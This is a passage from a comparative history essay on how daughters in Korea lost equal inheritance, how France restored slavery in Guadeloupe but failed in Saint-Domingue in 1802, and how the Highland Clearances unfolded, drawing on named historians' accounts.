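Such a reserve could shrink a daughter's inheritance without anyone giving up the principle of equality. If four children divide an estate of 100 by the code's formula, each daughter receives about 24. If the family first sets aside 50 for the rites and divides the rest equally, each daughter receives 12.5. Cho reports that the eldest son's portion grew and that people came to regard the ritual land as his personal property. Marie Kim finds that families soon considered the statutory fifth too small, and that from the eighteenth century, if not earlier, the ritual heir tended to receive everything.

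Historians disagree about when daughters lost equal inheritance. Deuchler thinks the principle of descent through men had taken root in ritual practice by 1600, and that families took more than a century to exclude daughters. Cho finds equal shares in documents well into the seventeenth century, and Peterson places the change late in that century. They may disagree partly because they are dating different things, since a family could adopt the new rites decades before it changed how it divided property. The 1661 and 1680 records fit the later dates better, but two families are too few to settle the question.

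### A rule that stayed in the code

Marie Kim says that Neo-Confucian ideas "gradually sidelined" the equal-shares rule, and her account of the law mentions no repeal. The clearest evidence that the rule survived is a handbook for magistrates written in 1821 by the scholar-official Chŏng Yak-yong. He blamed the equal division of slaves for ruining great families within two or three generations: "This is all because of the bad law." He wanted magistrates to ignore the code for elite families but apply it to families without much property. So the rule was still law more than a century after elite families had begun to disinherit daughters. It may still have had some effect, since Chŏng also complained of constant lawsuits over slaves, though the people suing could have been younger sons.

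The ritual heir oversaw the division of the estate after a three-year mourning period, so the person who gained most from reducing a daughter's share also had the most control over it. If she went to a magistrate, he had no body of precedent to follow, and magistrates often dismissed inheritance claims as matters outside the law. Kim argues that the state tolerated this mainly because it was weak. It could not administer the countryside without the landed families, and it had little reason to question how they divided their estates as long as its revenue was safe. Officials in the American South later similarly made a right meaningless in practice while the constitution still guaranteed it.

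The state's weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because the state enforced another right that the same code gave to women. Boram Kim (2023), in *Widows' Heir Adoption Seen through Legal Disputes in Late Joseon Korea*, studied widows who wanted to adopt a son for a dead husband. A widow's brothers-in-law often opposed this, since an adopted heir would inherit the estate ahead of them. In most of these disputes the state ruled for the widow, and it exiled several men who had made false accusations to get rid of a widow. The difference is that widows almost always adopted a boy from the husband's family, which continued the male line, while a daughter's share took land out of that line.

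Even the widows' right did not always protect them. In the late seventeenth century a distant cousin expelled Madam Park, the widow of Yi I's ritual heir, and her adopted son from her home. The cousin concealed the adoption, won the support of leading scholars and obtained the position of heir by royal order. Her husband's descendants were still petitioning for the position in the 1820s, without success. The same family had divided its property according to the code in 1566.

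### Land shortage, doctrine and family ambition

Deuchler connects the loss to a growing shortage of land. During the sixteenth century the government struggled to pay its officials, and many moved to the countryside, where they could still clear new land and build up estates. The Japanese invasions of 1592–98 interrupted this expansion. Good harvests followed the recovery, the population grew, and in the seventeenth century the pressure on land neared its peak. Equal division was now breaking up estates that families could no longer replenish with new land.

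According to Peterson, after generations of equal division a family might own an acre in one county, half an acre across the border and three more plots in another province, each inherited through a different ancestor. The owner's slaves did not necessarily live on his land, so he collected rent separately from each slave and each plot. The population was also booming in the late seventeenth century.

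The timing favours this explanation over one based on doctrine alone. Peterson points out that Koreans had been reading the Chinese texts that favoured the eldest son for about 1,200 years and had ignored that part. The Joseon government had promoted Neo-Confucianism since 1392 without ending equal inheritance. If doctrine had been enough, we would expect daughters to have lost their shares much sooner.

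Land shortage does not explain why daughters in particular lost their inheritance. Suppose every family owns 40 acres and has two sons and two daughters, who all marry into similar families. With equal shares, each child inherits 10 acres and each couple has 20. If only sons inherit, each son gets 20 acres, his wife brings none, and the couple again has 20. Excluding daughters therefore leaves the average couple with no more land. To keep a 40-acre estate whole, the family has to disinherit the younger son too.

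Excluding daughters keeps a family's land in one place and in the father's line. Keeping it in one place matters more if a bride moves to her husband's village. While couples lived with the wife's parents, her land was close by, but if she moved away, her share became another distant plot. The Confucian campaign to change marriage could therefore have given families a stronger practical reason to exclude daughters, even if they were indifferent to the doctrine. It is uncertain whether the dates fit this explanation. Deuchler says that most brides were already moving away when families excluded daughters, whereas Cho thinks that the custom of living with the wife's parents lasted until the eighteenth century.

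Elite families' wish to keep estates whole explains why younger sons also lost out. In China, daughters did not share in the land, but brothers still divided it equally. Korean families valued an undivided estate partly because it paid for the rites on which their standing depended. Marie Kim quotes an estimate by Deuchler that rituals could absorb up to 70% of a lineage's spending. Chŏng's advice also suggests that standing mattered. He wanted to exempt rich families from the equal-shares rule but keep it for poor ones, even though poor families had the stronger economic reason to avoid division, since their plots might become too small to live on.

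Deuchler and Peterson both argue that land shortage gave families a motive to cut daughters' shares, and that Confucian ritual gave them a respectable way to do it. Deuchler says that fathers often regretted the cuts and justified them by the needs of the rites. This combined explanation seems the most likely, but nobody has isolated the two causes as Raster could with the Estonian plagues.

A large set of division records could help separate the effects of land pressure and belief, if historians matched each record to the family's landholdings and religious practice. If land pressure was the main cause, families with the least land per child should have cut daughters' shares first, and daughters should have lost land before slaves, since slaves could move with a bride. If belief was the main cause, families that adopted Zhu Xi's rites early should have cut daughters' shares first, even if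 they had land to spare, and should have cut shares of land and slaves at the same time. Boram Kim cites a study of elite genealogies from 1450 to 1949 that links the rise of adoption to a falling number of sons per family. If that fall had already begun in the seventeenth century, those families were dividing their estates among fewer sons, which would weaken the case for land pressure.

The younger brothers' experience suggests that leverage mattered as well. They resented their demotion and cooperated only reluctantly in the new rites. The reformers needed their participation, and from the late sixteenth century families formed *munjung*, associations that gave all male descendants of an ancestor equal standing and came to own property in common. Deuchler interprets these as a concession to the old equality among brothers. Sisters received no such concession. The new rites did not require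 their participation, and once they had married and moved away they had little to bargain with. Google Arts & Culture describes one family's agreement that ancestral duties must never pass to anyone with a different family name, which ruled out a daughter's children.

### Daughters and widows in China

Chinese women also lost property rights as Confucian family rules spread, but there the government changed the law. Historians disagree about how much right to property daughters had before then.

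The debate concerns the Song dynasty, which ruled from 960 until the Mongols completed their conquest in 1276. In *Women, Property, and Confucian Reaction in Sung and Yuan China (960-1368)*, Bettine Birge argues that women received more property under the Song than ever before in Chinese history. Judges and officials reinterpreted the law so that considerable assets passed to daughters, and a wife could take her property into a second marriage. Confucian philosophers objected but did not manage to change the law. Then the Mongols brought in customs such as the levirate, which allowed a man to marry his brother's widow and stop her from returning to her parents. Years of conflicting rulings followed, which Birge thinks gave Confucian reformers their opportunity. The new rules restricted women's property and discouraged widows from remarrying.

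On this account, the decline started with a conquest and a change of doctrine. Land shortage explains it poorly, because women's property rights improved under the Song even though China's population had doubled between the eighth and eleventh centuries. The comparison is imperfect, since better rice and irrigation had greatly increased harvests over the same period, and trade had created wealth other than land.

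Kathryn Bernhardt (2014), in *Women and Property in China, 960–1949, Introduction and Conclusion*, disputes other scholars' claim that a law in Song China entitled a daughter to half a son's share. She concludes that no such law existed and that daughters inherited only if they had no brothers. She dates the main loss of women's inheritance rights to the early Ming dynasty, which followed Mongol rule in 1368. The Ming required a man without sons to have a nephew from his father's side as his heir, and a daughter then ranked behind all her male cousins on that side, out to fourth cousins. A widow without sons, who had once inherited her husband's estate, now only looked after it for the nephew.

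Bernhardt estimates that 6 to 12% of daughters grew up without a surviving brother, so the Ming rule affected a minority of daughters. About one wife in five was also at risk because her husband had no surviving son, and as many as one woman in three would have been in one position or the other. Judges later reversed some of the loss by letting widows who did not remarry choose among the nephews, and the government made this law in the mid-Qing period.

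Yoshirō Takahashi (2015), in *Orphaned Daughters*, accepts that Song rules assigned property to daughters but denies that this amounted to a right to inherit like a son's. The rules protected girls whose parents had died, so that they would still receive what their parents would have given them, such as a dowry. On this reading, later dynasties kept the principle after dropping the rules, because magistrates continued to protect orphaned daughters at their discretion.

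A survey of the debate, *Women of Property in China, 960–1368* (2004), sides largely with Birge. If a court would uphold the orphan's claim, it was a legal right in the sense used for the other cases, whatever its purpose. But the right was narrow, and replacing it with a magistrate's discretion was a much smaller loss than Korea's, where daughters had inherited alongside their brothers. China also restored women's inheritance earlier, through the Republican civil code of 1929–30. The code gave women the same inheritance rights as men in principle, although Bernhardt found that in court they lost some old powers as they gained new ones.

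### How equal inheritance returned in Korea

Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and left most family matters to Korean custom, as its officials and judges understood it. According to an official survey of customs, a dead man's property passed to his ritual heir, with a part for the heir's brothers. In 1924 the colonial High Court held that, by custom, a married daughter who belonged to another household was no longer an heir, though in 1933 it ruled that a mother's property went to her sons and daughters alike. Marie Kim considers the case law unsettled, but courts seem to have begun turning the exclusion of daughters into law at this stage, roughly two centuries after the practice had changed.

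Reformers tried to reverse this during the colonial period. In 1924 Japanese officials proposed that a family without sons could adopt its son-in-law as heir, and presented the plan as a way of giving daughters an inheritance. *Rules of the House* (Lim 2019) shows that the officials wanted to bring Korean law closer to Japan's and that some Korean reformers supported them. Conservative members of the government's Korean advisory council delayed the change until 1939. Even then, Korean women had weaker inheritance rights than women in Japan.

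South Korea's 1948 constitution promised equality between the sexes, but under the family law of 1958 an unmarried daughter inherited half as much as a younger son, and a married daughter a quarter as much. This was still an improvement, since married daughters had previously inherited nothing. Lee Tai Young, the country's first woman lawyer, had campaigned for full equality. According to Cho, the chief justice told Lee that not "one jot or tittle" of the law would change in his lifetime.

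The next reform, in 1977, raised the unmarried daughter's share to 100 and left the married daughter's at 25. Park Chung Hee's military-backed government wanted couples to stop at two children, and it had concluded that many kept going because they wanted a son. Better rights for daughters might weaken that preference. Confucian organisations, which claimed a million supporting signatures, opposed the campaigners in the name of Korean tradition. Few people on either side may have known how recent that tradition was. In 1975 the editors of one lineage's old papers found a document that divided property equally among seven sons and daughters, and concluded that their ancestors must have been exceptional.

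Women had been able to vote since 1948, but this gave them little leverage while presidents ruled by decree. In the mid-1980s, a reform bill had 300,000 supporting signatures but did not reach the floor of the National Assembly because only seven members would sign it. Mass protests forced the government to accept direct presidential elections in 1987, and politicians began to compete for women's votes. In December 1989, the Assembly gave all children equal inheritance shares, whether or not they had married. The reform took effect in 1991 according to Marie Kim, or in 1992 according to Cho. By then, most South Koreans no longer lived off family land, which may have made equal division easier to accept, but the campaigners based their case on the constitution.

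The change came more than forty years after the constitution promised equality and about three centuries after families began to cut daughters out, and it was still incomplete. Cho noted in 1998 that parents could get round the law by giving property to their sons while they were alive, and that the eldest son still succeeded his father as legal head of the household. The state replaced the household registers with individual ones in 2008. Deuchler adds that court decisions have helped women regain full membership in their lineages and the right to perform ancestral rites. Part of the ritual heir's privilege remains law. Whoever performs the rites inherits the property set aside for that purpose, outside the ordinary rules of succession, and the Constitutional Court upheld this in 2008.

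## Slavery restored in the French colonies in 1802

In Guadeloupe, a French colony in the Caribbean, officials returned about 90,000 free people to slavery in little more than a year. This was much faster than the change in Korea, where families took generations to stop daughters from inheriting family land. France had freed the enslaved people of Guadeloupe in 1794 and made them citizens, partly because it needed soldiers. It began to reverse this decision in 1802, soon after making peace with Britain. The same government failed to restore slavery in Saint-Domingue, where the people defeated its army and founded Haiti.

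### Emancipation during a war

In 1789, slaves made up 89% of the inhabitants of Saint-Domingue (434,424 people) and 84% of those of Guadeloupe (89,833), according to a course booklet from Université Paris 1. In 1791, slaves in Saint-Domingue began the largest slave revolt in history. France was soon at war with Britain and Spain too. In 1793, two French commissioners in Saint-Domingue, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, abolished slavery there.

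On 4 February 1794 the National Convention, France's revolutionary parliament, heard three delegates from Saint-Domingue, one black, one white and one of mixed race, and promptly voted to abolish slavery in every colony. It also declared that "all men, without distinction of color" living in the colonies were French citizens with full constitutional rights. According to Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Decree of the National Convention of 4 February 1794*, the decree helped win the rebels in Saint-Domingue over to France against Britain and Spain.

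It is hard to say whether principle or military need mattered more in the abolition of slavery. The Declaration of the Rights of Man had set out the principle in 1789, more than four years before abolition. But the deputies freed everyone, including people who could never fight, which was more than they needed to do to recruit soldiers. In 1798 the legislature strengthened abolition by bringing the colonies under the constitution and ordinary French law.

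The military benefits came quickly. The commissioner Victor Hugues recaptured Guadeloupe from the British in 1794, then used former slaves to defend it and to attack British colonies. In Saint-Domingue, Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, came to command 20,000 men and became governor. The British navy kept France from sending a large army across the Atlantic, so France depended on these troops to hold its colonies.

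Abolition did not take effect everywhere. Britain occupied Martinique, and planters on the Indian Ocean islands of Réunion and Mauritius refused to apply the decree, so people on those two islands remained enslaved although they were legally free.

### Plantation work after emancipation

Even where abolition took effect, the government made most freed people keep working on plantations as "cultivators". *Napoléon voulait-il rétablir l'esclavage en Haïti ?* (Girard 2011) describes the rules in Saint-Domingue. Planters had to pay cultivators and treat them well. Cultivators could change plantations when a contract ended, but could not move to a town or farm a plot alone. Louverture later bound them to one plantation for life and cut their pay, and his deputy Jean-Jacques Dessalines punished resisters with extreme severity. Louverture had acquired many plantations himself, and in 1801 he encouraged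 slave traders in Jamaica to sell their captives to Saint-Domingue, where they would have worked as cultivators.

In Guadeloupe, too, planters paid low wages, if they paid any, so the freed people had far fewer rights in practice than in law. Still, nobody could legally sell them or their children, and some black men had become officers and even generals.

### What peace with Britain changed

Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in November 1799. The next month he promised the people of Saint-Domingue that the freedom and equality of black people there would never change, according to Fondation Napoléon's *Le rétablissement de l’esclavage par Napoléon* (2020). He had a practical reason. In 1800 he told his Council of State that Britain would have Saint-Domingue unless the black population's interest in its own freedom tied it to France. Free workers might make less sugar than slaves, he said,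 but France would gain a citadel full of friendly soldiers.

In March 1801 Bonaparte signed a letter promoting Louverture but never sent it. By May he had struck Louverture off the list of officers and ordered troops to assemble. Girard attributes the reversal to strategy, because Britain had made its first peace proposals and Louverture had arrested France's representative and invaded the Spanish part of the island against orders. After France and Britain signed preliminary peace terms in October, Bonaparte enlarged the expedition to 21,000 men and committed two-thirds of the French navy to it.

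Peace with Britain made black soldiers less necessary and let French troops cross the ocean to disarm them. It also reopened the sugar trade, which Bonaparte hoped France and Spain would dominate together. Plantation labour therefore became more valuable to France, which gave the powerful a reason to use force, as in Domar's model of serfdom.

Historians disagree about how much the planters influenced Bonaparte. Fondation Napoléon describes intense lobbying, and *The Counter-Revolution of 1802 in the French Colonies* points out that slave owners had received no compensation in 1794 and wanted slavery back. Bonaparte later blamed their clamour for the expedition to Saint-Domingue. Girard doubts this explanation, because Bonaparte had an obvious motive to blame others for a disaster. The planters disagreed among themselves, and several thought slavery could not be restored in Saint-Domingue.

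That objection is less convincing for Guadeloupe, because by 1802 supporters of slavery held high office. *A propos de la découverte de l'arrêté consulaire du 16 juillet 1802* (Niort and Richard, 2009) describes Denis Decrès, the minister for the navy and colonies, as openly in favour of slavery and says he had pressed Bonaparte for months to restore it.

### The law of 20 May 1802

Many historians say that the law of 20 May 1802 restored slavery, but it mostly concerned colonies where slavery had never ended. It had four articles:

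1. Slavery would continue, under the rules from before 1789, in the colonies that Britain was returning to France: Martinique, Saint Lucia and Tobago.
2. The same would apply in the French colonies beyond the Cape of Good Hope, which included Réunion and Mauritius.
3. The slave trade to all these colonies would resume.
4. For ten years the government could rule the colonies by regulation, whatever earlier laws had provided.

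The Tribunate, one of the legislative chambers, approved the law by 54 votes to 27. The first three articles did not apply to Guadeloupe, Saint-Domingue or French Guiana, where abolition had taken effect. The fourth article endangered people there because it let Bonaparte decide their status without another vote.

### How officials restored slavery in Guadeloupe

In late 1801 opponents in Guadeloupe expelled the French governor, Lacrosse, and an officer of colour took over as head of a provisional council. General Antoine Richepance arrived in May 1802 with 3,600 soldiers and easily occupied the main positions. Fondation Napoléon's *Napoléon et la Guadeloupe* (2020) estimates that Louis Delgrès, a colonel of colour who had been born free, gathered just over 1,000 fighters against him. On 14 May Richepance promised not to infringe anyone's freedom in the slightest. By the end of the month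 he had crushed the main revolt, and Delgrès, surrounded, had blown himself up with about 300 companions.

A military commission passed 250 death sentences, and the French deported about 5,000 people. Richepance lost about 40% of his men to fighting and disease. The total number of islanders who died is unknown. Abenon (1995), in *Les conséquences démographiques de la Révolution à la Guadeloupe (1750-1813)*, notes that nobody counted those whom the French executed or deported. He estimates that the events of 1802 and Hugues's earlier executions together had hundreds, perhaps thousands, of victims.

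On 13 July Bonaparte wrote to Decrès that Guadeloupe should have slavery, as Martinique did, and asked for the greatest secrecy. On 16 July he signed an order that placed the colony under the laws in force there in 1789, without mentioning slavery. A draft had provided for publication in the official bulletin, but Bonaparte removed this and wrote in the margin that only the minister was to receive the text. Niort and Richard, who found the original order in the national archives, argue that it was unlawful. They reason that the constitution required laws for the colonies, so an order could not repeal the abolition of 1794, and that the fourth article of the May law could not override the constitution. If they are right, the 46 years of slavery that followed in Guadeloupe were illegal.

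Richepance issued his own order on 17 July, before Bonaparte's could have crossed the Atlantic. It allowed only white people to call themselves French citizens. People of colour without an individual deed of manumission had to return to the estates they had belonged to before the war, although Richepance could make exceptions for soldiers who had served honourably. He ended wages, made owners responsible for food and clothing, and allowed them to whip and lock up their workers. He too avoided the word "slave". The next day a man accepted 6,100 livres to give up his "rights" over a woman named Charlotte and her four children, in a deed that did not call the transaction a sale.

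Richepance died of fever in September. Lacrosse took over and received Bonaparte's order that month but did not publish it. Only 450 of the expedition's soldiers were fit for duty, and Lacrosse told Decrès that a gradual return to the old system would meet fewer obstacles. He and the colonial prefect finally used the word "slave" in a regulation of April 1803, and the next governor, Ernouf, proclaimed Bonaparte's order in May.

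No direct count exists of the people who were re-enslaved. The nearest figure, which Abenon takes from the 1804 census, is 91,146 slaves, compared with 90,139 in 1790. Some of those counted in 1804 may have arrived in the colony after 1794, and these censuses often undercounted slaves. Guiana, which had 10,748 slaves in 1789, followed in December 1802. According to Éduscol, the French education ministry's site for teachers, the order for Guiana also restored slavery without naming it.

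### How Saint-Domingue escaped

General Victoire Leclerc, Bonaparte's brother-in-law, landed in Saint-Domingue in February 1802. Most historians believe he came to restore slavery. Girard disagrees, partly because Leclerc's secret instructions referred to free cultivators. Leclerc promised to maintain abolition, and several black generals joined him. Louverture accepted a ceasefire in the spring, and Leclerc soon deported him to France. Leclerc's labour code was almost a copy of Louverture's, which Leclerc admitted was stricter than anything he would have dared to propose himself.

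Yellow fever broke out in late April and left Leclerc dependent on black troops. Girard considers this the main reason Leclerc did not restore slavery. In July Leclerc told Decrès not to think of restoring it for some time, but added that his own successor would find everything ready.

Leclerc had already begun to disarm the population. Sonthonax and Louverture had told former slaves that only their weapons would guarantee their freedom, so many concluded that slavery was coming back. In August some prisoners from Guadeloupe swam ashore from a French ship and told the rebels what had happened there. The revolt spread, and Leclerc decided on what he called a war of extermination. After his troops began drowning whole units of black soldiers, Dessalines and other black generals changed sides. Leclerc died of yellow fever in November. Britain and France went back to war in May 1803, and a British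 blockade cut off the French army. The French evacuated their last major town that November, and Dessalines declared Haiti's independence on 1 January 1804.

BnF's *The 1802 Expedition to Saint-Domingue (Haiti) and the Louisiana Purchase* puts the original expedition at about 40,000 people, including sailors. Island Luminous, a history site at Florida International University, estimates that Bonaparte had sent between 44,000 and 48,000 men to the island by spring 1803, and that only 7,000 remained by the end of that summer. Deaths among the inhabitants are much harder to estimate, but French troops killed thousands. After independence, Haiti's rulers kept forcing cultivators to stay on plantations until the 1820s.

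The same decree had freed the people of both colonies, and both faced the same French government, so neither the decree nor the government can explain why only one colony kept its freedom. The balance of forces did differ. Richepance had more than three soldiers for each of Delgrès's fighters, while Leclerc's first army was about the size of Louverture's. Saint-Domingue also had nearly five times as many people to draw on as Guadeloupe. But disease and the British blockade also helped the rebels there, and two colonies are too few to show how much each factor mattered. Events in each colony also affected the other. News from Guadeloupe helped turn a partial revolt in Saint-Domingue into a general one, and fear of a similar revolt made Lacrosse more cautious in Guadeloupe.

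### Did freedom depend on the need for soldiers?

Much of the evidence suggests that it did. Bonaparte upheld emancipation while he was at war with Britain and turned against it once peace was in sight. Leclerc's successor in Saint-Domingue, Donatien de Rochambeau, openly favoured slavery, but he never restored it there, perhaps because some bands of cultivators were still fighting on his side. Even in Guadeloupe, a general who was short of men in October 1802 admitted black men to a militia and promised them freedom for good conduct. (Clan chiefs in the Scottish Highlands had a similar reason to value their tenants while they needed fighting men.)

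But Ernouf proclaimed Bonaparte's order in the same month that the war with Britain resumed. If the need for soldiers had been enough, France would have freed the people of Guadeloupe again, as it had in 1794. It kept them in slavery, and Britain captured the island in 1810. France may have done so because it had killed or deported many of the black soldiers it might have used, and the survivors had little reason to believe another promise.

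Alternatively, a new regime and its racial ideology may have been enough to end emancipation. The constitutions of 1793 and 1795 had included declarations of rights that banned slavery, but Bonaparte's constitution of 1799 had no such declaration and placed the colonies under special laws. His government also took measures that had little to do with sugar. In July 1802 it barred people of colour from entering mainland France without permission, and in January 1803 it banned marriages there between black and white people. In Guadeloupe, even people whose families had been free before the Revolution lost the equality they had gained in 1792. The draft of Bonaparte's order for Guadeloupe cited falling harvests, but also accused black people of misusing their freedom.

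A change of regime cannot explain the timing, however, because Bonaparte ruled for more than two years before he restored slavery anywhere. Girard concludes that Bonaparte preferred slavery and maintained or restored it wherever he could. Most plausibly, ideology and the value of sugar made his government want slavery, while the war and the black armies held it back. The effect of the falling need for soldiers cannot be isolated, because peace also made it easier to send an army and more profitable to grow sugar.

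It is also uncertain whether a government more committed to the principles of 1794 would have upheld abolition in peacetime. None had the chance, because France was at war with Britain from the abolition decree until Bonaparte made peace. The second abolition, in 1848, is some evidence that the regime mattered, because a new republic enacted it when France was at peace with Britain and had no need to recruit the people it freed.

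## The Highland Clearances: tenants whose labour was no longer wanted

The Highland Clearances were mass evictions of small tenants in the north and west of Scotland, mostly between about 1750 and 1860. According to ScotlandsPeople, the official site for Scotland's historical records, landlords evicted tens of thousands of people, mainly to make room for sheep. Highland landlords once valued their tenants as soldiers, as France had valued the freed people of Guadeloupe, and for some decades many landlords also needed them to gather seaweed. When those needs ended, sheep farmers could pay far more for the land than the tenants could. Of the historical cases, this one comes closest to labour losing its value. Yet in 1886 the remaining tenants gained legal rights their ancestors had never had.

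### Land in return for military service

A clan chief let much of his land to tacksmen, leaseholders who were often his relatives, and they sublet it to small farmers. The cottars, who ranked lowest, had a cottage and little or no land. The farmers paid rent in money, produce and labour, and fought for the chief when he called on them. In return they expected him to find land for them and their children. Gaelic speakers called this claim *dùthchas*. Scots law did not recognise the claim and gave landlords a clear power to evict.

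Richards (2007), in *Debating the Highland Clearances*, doubts that the custom of *dùthchas* protected everyone. He cites Robert Dodgshon's finding that tenants turned over rapidly long before the sheep arrived, and that cottars were the easiest to remove. As early as 1669, the duke of Argyll and his son turned sixty small tenants off some of the islands without providing them anywhere to go. *Dùthchas* may have worked as a right in practice for established farming families, but it can't have given cottars much protection.

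Chiefs lost their own military reason for keeping tenants after the British army defeated the Jacobites at Culloden in 1746, ending their attempt to restore the Stuart dynasty. The government then pacified the region by force, and no chief led his clan to war again. But landlords soon began using their tenants to raise regiments for the crown. Richards reports that as many as 85,000 Highlanders probably served between 1756 and 1815. Some landlords explicitly tied tenancy to military service. In 1794 Alexander Macdonell of Glengarry resolved to evict any small tenant who refused to enlist for him. The Sutherland estate made special arrangements for tenants who joined up, and their families felt betrayed when it later evicted them. After Waterloo the army needed far fewer men.

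Meanwhile wool prices had risen steeply, and from the 1770s sheep farmers offered rents that small tenants could not match. In Argyll the number of sheep grew from almost none in 1760 to 278,000 in 1800 and 827,000 in 1855. Sheep farms hired few people. In winter their flocks also needed the low ground where tenants had grown crops, so landlords who hoped to have both sheep and people usually had to move the people.

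### The kelp boom

In the eighteenth century, kelp was the hard, alkali-rich residue left by burning seaweed. Glassmakers, soapmakers and linen bleachers bought it. Families cut the weed from the rocks at low tide, carried it up the shore on their backs, dried it and melted it down in stone-lined pits. They needed more than 20 tons of seaweed to make a ton of kelp.

Warde reports in *Tiree* that a ton of kelp sold for £2 around 1750, £10 around 1800 and £20 in 1810. War had cut off supplies of rival alkalis, and the government taxed barilla, a Spanish alkali made from a coastal shrub. By then the Highlands and Islands were sending 20,000 tons a year south, and *The Past*, a history magazine, estimates that the industry employed around 10,000 families across Scotland at its height.

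Kelp changed what landlords wanted from their tenants. On the Hebridean island of Tiree, the duke of Argyll had been trying since 1771 to merge the small farms into a few large ones, which would have left many islanders without land. He gave this up once he realised what kelp could earn. He still cleared inland farms, but he resettled the people near the shore on crofts (small individual holdings) and promised them new housing and secure tenure. In 1805–6 the islanders paid their entire rent of £2,606 in kelp. The price they received for making it had hardly risen. Hebridean Connections' *Hebridean Kelpers* explains that many landlords took the profit by keeping the seaweed rights when they let the land.

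Tiree's crofts were too small to live on, so the crofters had to do other work. James Hunter, a historian of crofting, argues that Highland landlords deliberately made crofts too small, so that tenants would have to work for them, although the Open University's *Global economy* dates this practice to the years after the Napoleonic Wars.

Landlords also tried to stop people from emigrating. They supported the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which limited the number of passengers a ship could carry and required better food and hygiene on board. The Act may have spared some emigrants a terrible voyage, but it also raised fares, which suited landlords who needed workers. Lords in eastern Europe had bound serfs for a similar reason, though a high fare is a much weaker restraint than serfdom.

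### When kelp stopped paying

Suppose a family makes four tons of kelp in a summer, and the landlord spends £5 a ton on paying the family and shipping the kelp. At £20 a ton, he makes £60 a year from the family's work and has good reason to keep them on his land. At £4 a ton, he loses £4 a year, so he does better to stop making kelp. The family is then worth only its rent to him, and a sheep farmer can easily pay more.

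Real prices fell about that far. According to Warde, a ton of kelp sold for just over £9 in 1823 and £3 13s in 1828. The government had cut the duties on barilla and abolished the tax on salt, and in Liverpool the manufacturer James Muspratt had begun to make soda from salt on an industrial scale. His process put kelpers out of work, much as the mechanical harvester later did to cotton pickers in the American South. On Tiree, where kelp had employed at least half the adults during the season, nobody made any after 1837.

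By then many more people depended on the kelp industry. Tiree's population had grown from about 1,500 in 1747 to 4,453 in 1831. The journalist Hugh Miller, a fierce critic of the landlords, thought kelp work had encouraged this growth. The landlords now wanted fewer people. Richards reports that by 1880 clearances had halved the population of Tiree, which the dukes of Argyll still owned.

Duncan Shaw, who managed the Clanranald estate in the Outer Hebrides, explained the new reasoning in an 1827 letter. Kelp from two districts no longer covered its costs, so he wanted to stop making it there, clear the land for pasture and send the people to Canada. He estimated the passage at about £2 a head, plus up to £2 for food. The estate wanted the government to help pay, but Shaw insisted that landlords should influence who went. Otherwise, he warned, "the most wealthy and industrious of our Population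 will Emigrate". Parliament had repealed the 1803 Act by the end of the decade.

### The Sutherland estate

The most famous clearances took place in Sutherland, in the far north, where the countess of Sutherland owned more than a million acres. Her husband, the marquis of Stafford, was one of the richest men in Britain, so the couple cleared the land by choice, not to escape bankruptcy.

The estate let its first big sheep farm in 1807 and removed about 300 people to make way for it. In 1813 tenants in the Strath of Kildonan drove away sheep farmers who had come to inspect the land, and the authorities sent in the army. The following year the estate removed about 430 families, some 2,000 people, from Strathnaver and Brora. It removed another 425 families in 1819 and 522 in 1820. According to Richards, the whole plan was to relocate most of 15,000 people. The surviving figures for removals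 add up to roughly half of that, but they are incomplete.

Sheep farming promised a large gain, with rents rising by 400% in some cases. James Loch, the estate's commissioner, defended the clearances as good for the tenants too, arguing in his 1820 account, which Richards reprints, that the mountains suited sheep but were unfit for people. When the crops failed in 1816–17, people in the hills had lived on nettle broth and on cattle blood mixed with oatmeal, and the estate had spent nearly £9,000 on meal for those without cattle. On the coast they could fish for herring, while the sheep supplied wool to the mills of Yorkshire. Loch had also found 408 families living on the estate without paying rent to anyone.

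The terms for the 1819 and 1820 evictions were generous by the standards of the time. The estate gave well over a year's notice, cancelled arrears and charged no rent for the final year. By its own figures for 1819, 68% of the evicted tenants took other land on the estate and only 2% emigrated. Many other landlords made no provision, like the Baltic nobles who were evicting freed serfs in the same period.

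The Swiss economist Sismondi read Loch's account and calculated that the countess had taken back 794,000 acres and left the people 6,000, or about two acres per family. He conceded that the expulsion was legal, but asked whether anyone would dare to call it just. The evictions were often brutal. Patrick Sellar, who carried out the 1814 evictions, had leased one of the new sheep farms for himself. His men burned roof timbers so that families could not move back in. An old woman died a few days after they burned her house, and a court tried Sellar for culpable homicide but acquitted him in 1816.

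The Sutherland estate no longer needed its tenants' labour in the hills, but it still hoped to profit from their work on the coast. It invested heavily in harbours and villages, with disappointing results. The population held up for a decade or more and then declined. Richards thinks the people who moved to the coast lost status but were not necessarily worse off materially.

### Relief during the potato famine

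Crofters came to rely on potatoes because a small plot could feed a family. Potato blight reached the Highlands in 1846, a year after Ireland, and kept returning for about a decade. Food ran out across much of the north-west and the Hebrides.

The government sent oatmeal, charities raised a large relief fund, and officials pressed landlords to feed their own tenants. Some landlords bankrupted themselves this way, while others left their tenants to the charities. Richards judges that landlords generally behaved responsibly and that death rates in the region probably fell during the crisis. Many crofters could no longer pay their rent, so the landlords' need for them cannot explain the relief effort. Sympathy and the fear of a catastrophe like Ireland's probably mattered more. Relief was also affordable because no more than 200,000 people were ever seriously at risk.

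But relief often ended in removal. From 1849 rumours spread that the government would make landlords support destitute people who were fit to work. Paying a family's fare once would be cheaper than feeding it indefinitely, and between 1846 and 1856 landlords paid for almost 11,000 people to emigrate. In principle these people agreed to go, but for many the alternative was eviction. The Highland and Island Emigration Society, a charity, sent another 5,000 or so to Australia, where labour no longer wanted in the Highlands was in demand because the gold rushes had left employers desperate for workers.

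### Landlords, debt and overpopulation

Historians still argue about who or what was to blame. James Hunter emphasises the landlords' choices, and holds that they destroyed whole communities to pay for a fashionable way of life. Michael Fry thinks such accounts absurdly exaggerate the landlords' guilt. He points out that the population of the Highlands rose during the main decades of clearance, and that many emigrants left on their own initiative. T. M. Devine stresses that the population was growing while employment shrank, an imbalance he thinks only a disaster on the scale of the famine could have corrected.

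The population did grow quickly in the north and west of the Highlands, where people were poorest. It rose by 34% between 1755 and 1800, and by another 53% before 1841. It grew much less in the south and east, where people could easily move to the Lowland towns. But landlords contributed to overpopulation by encouraging people to settle on the coast while kelp was profitable, then letting much of the best land to sheep farmers. Norman Macleod, a minister who raised money for famine relief, denied that the population had increased much and blamed the loss of small farms on sheep and deer.

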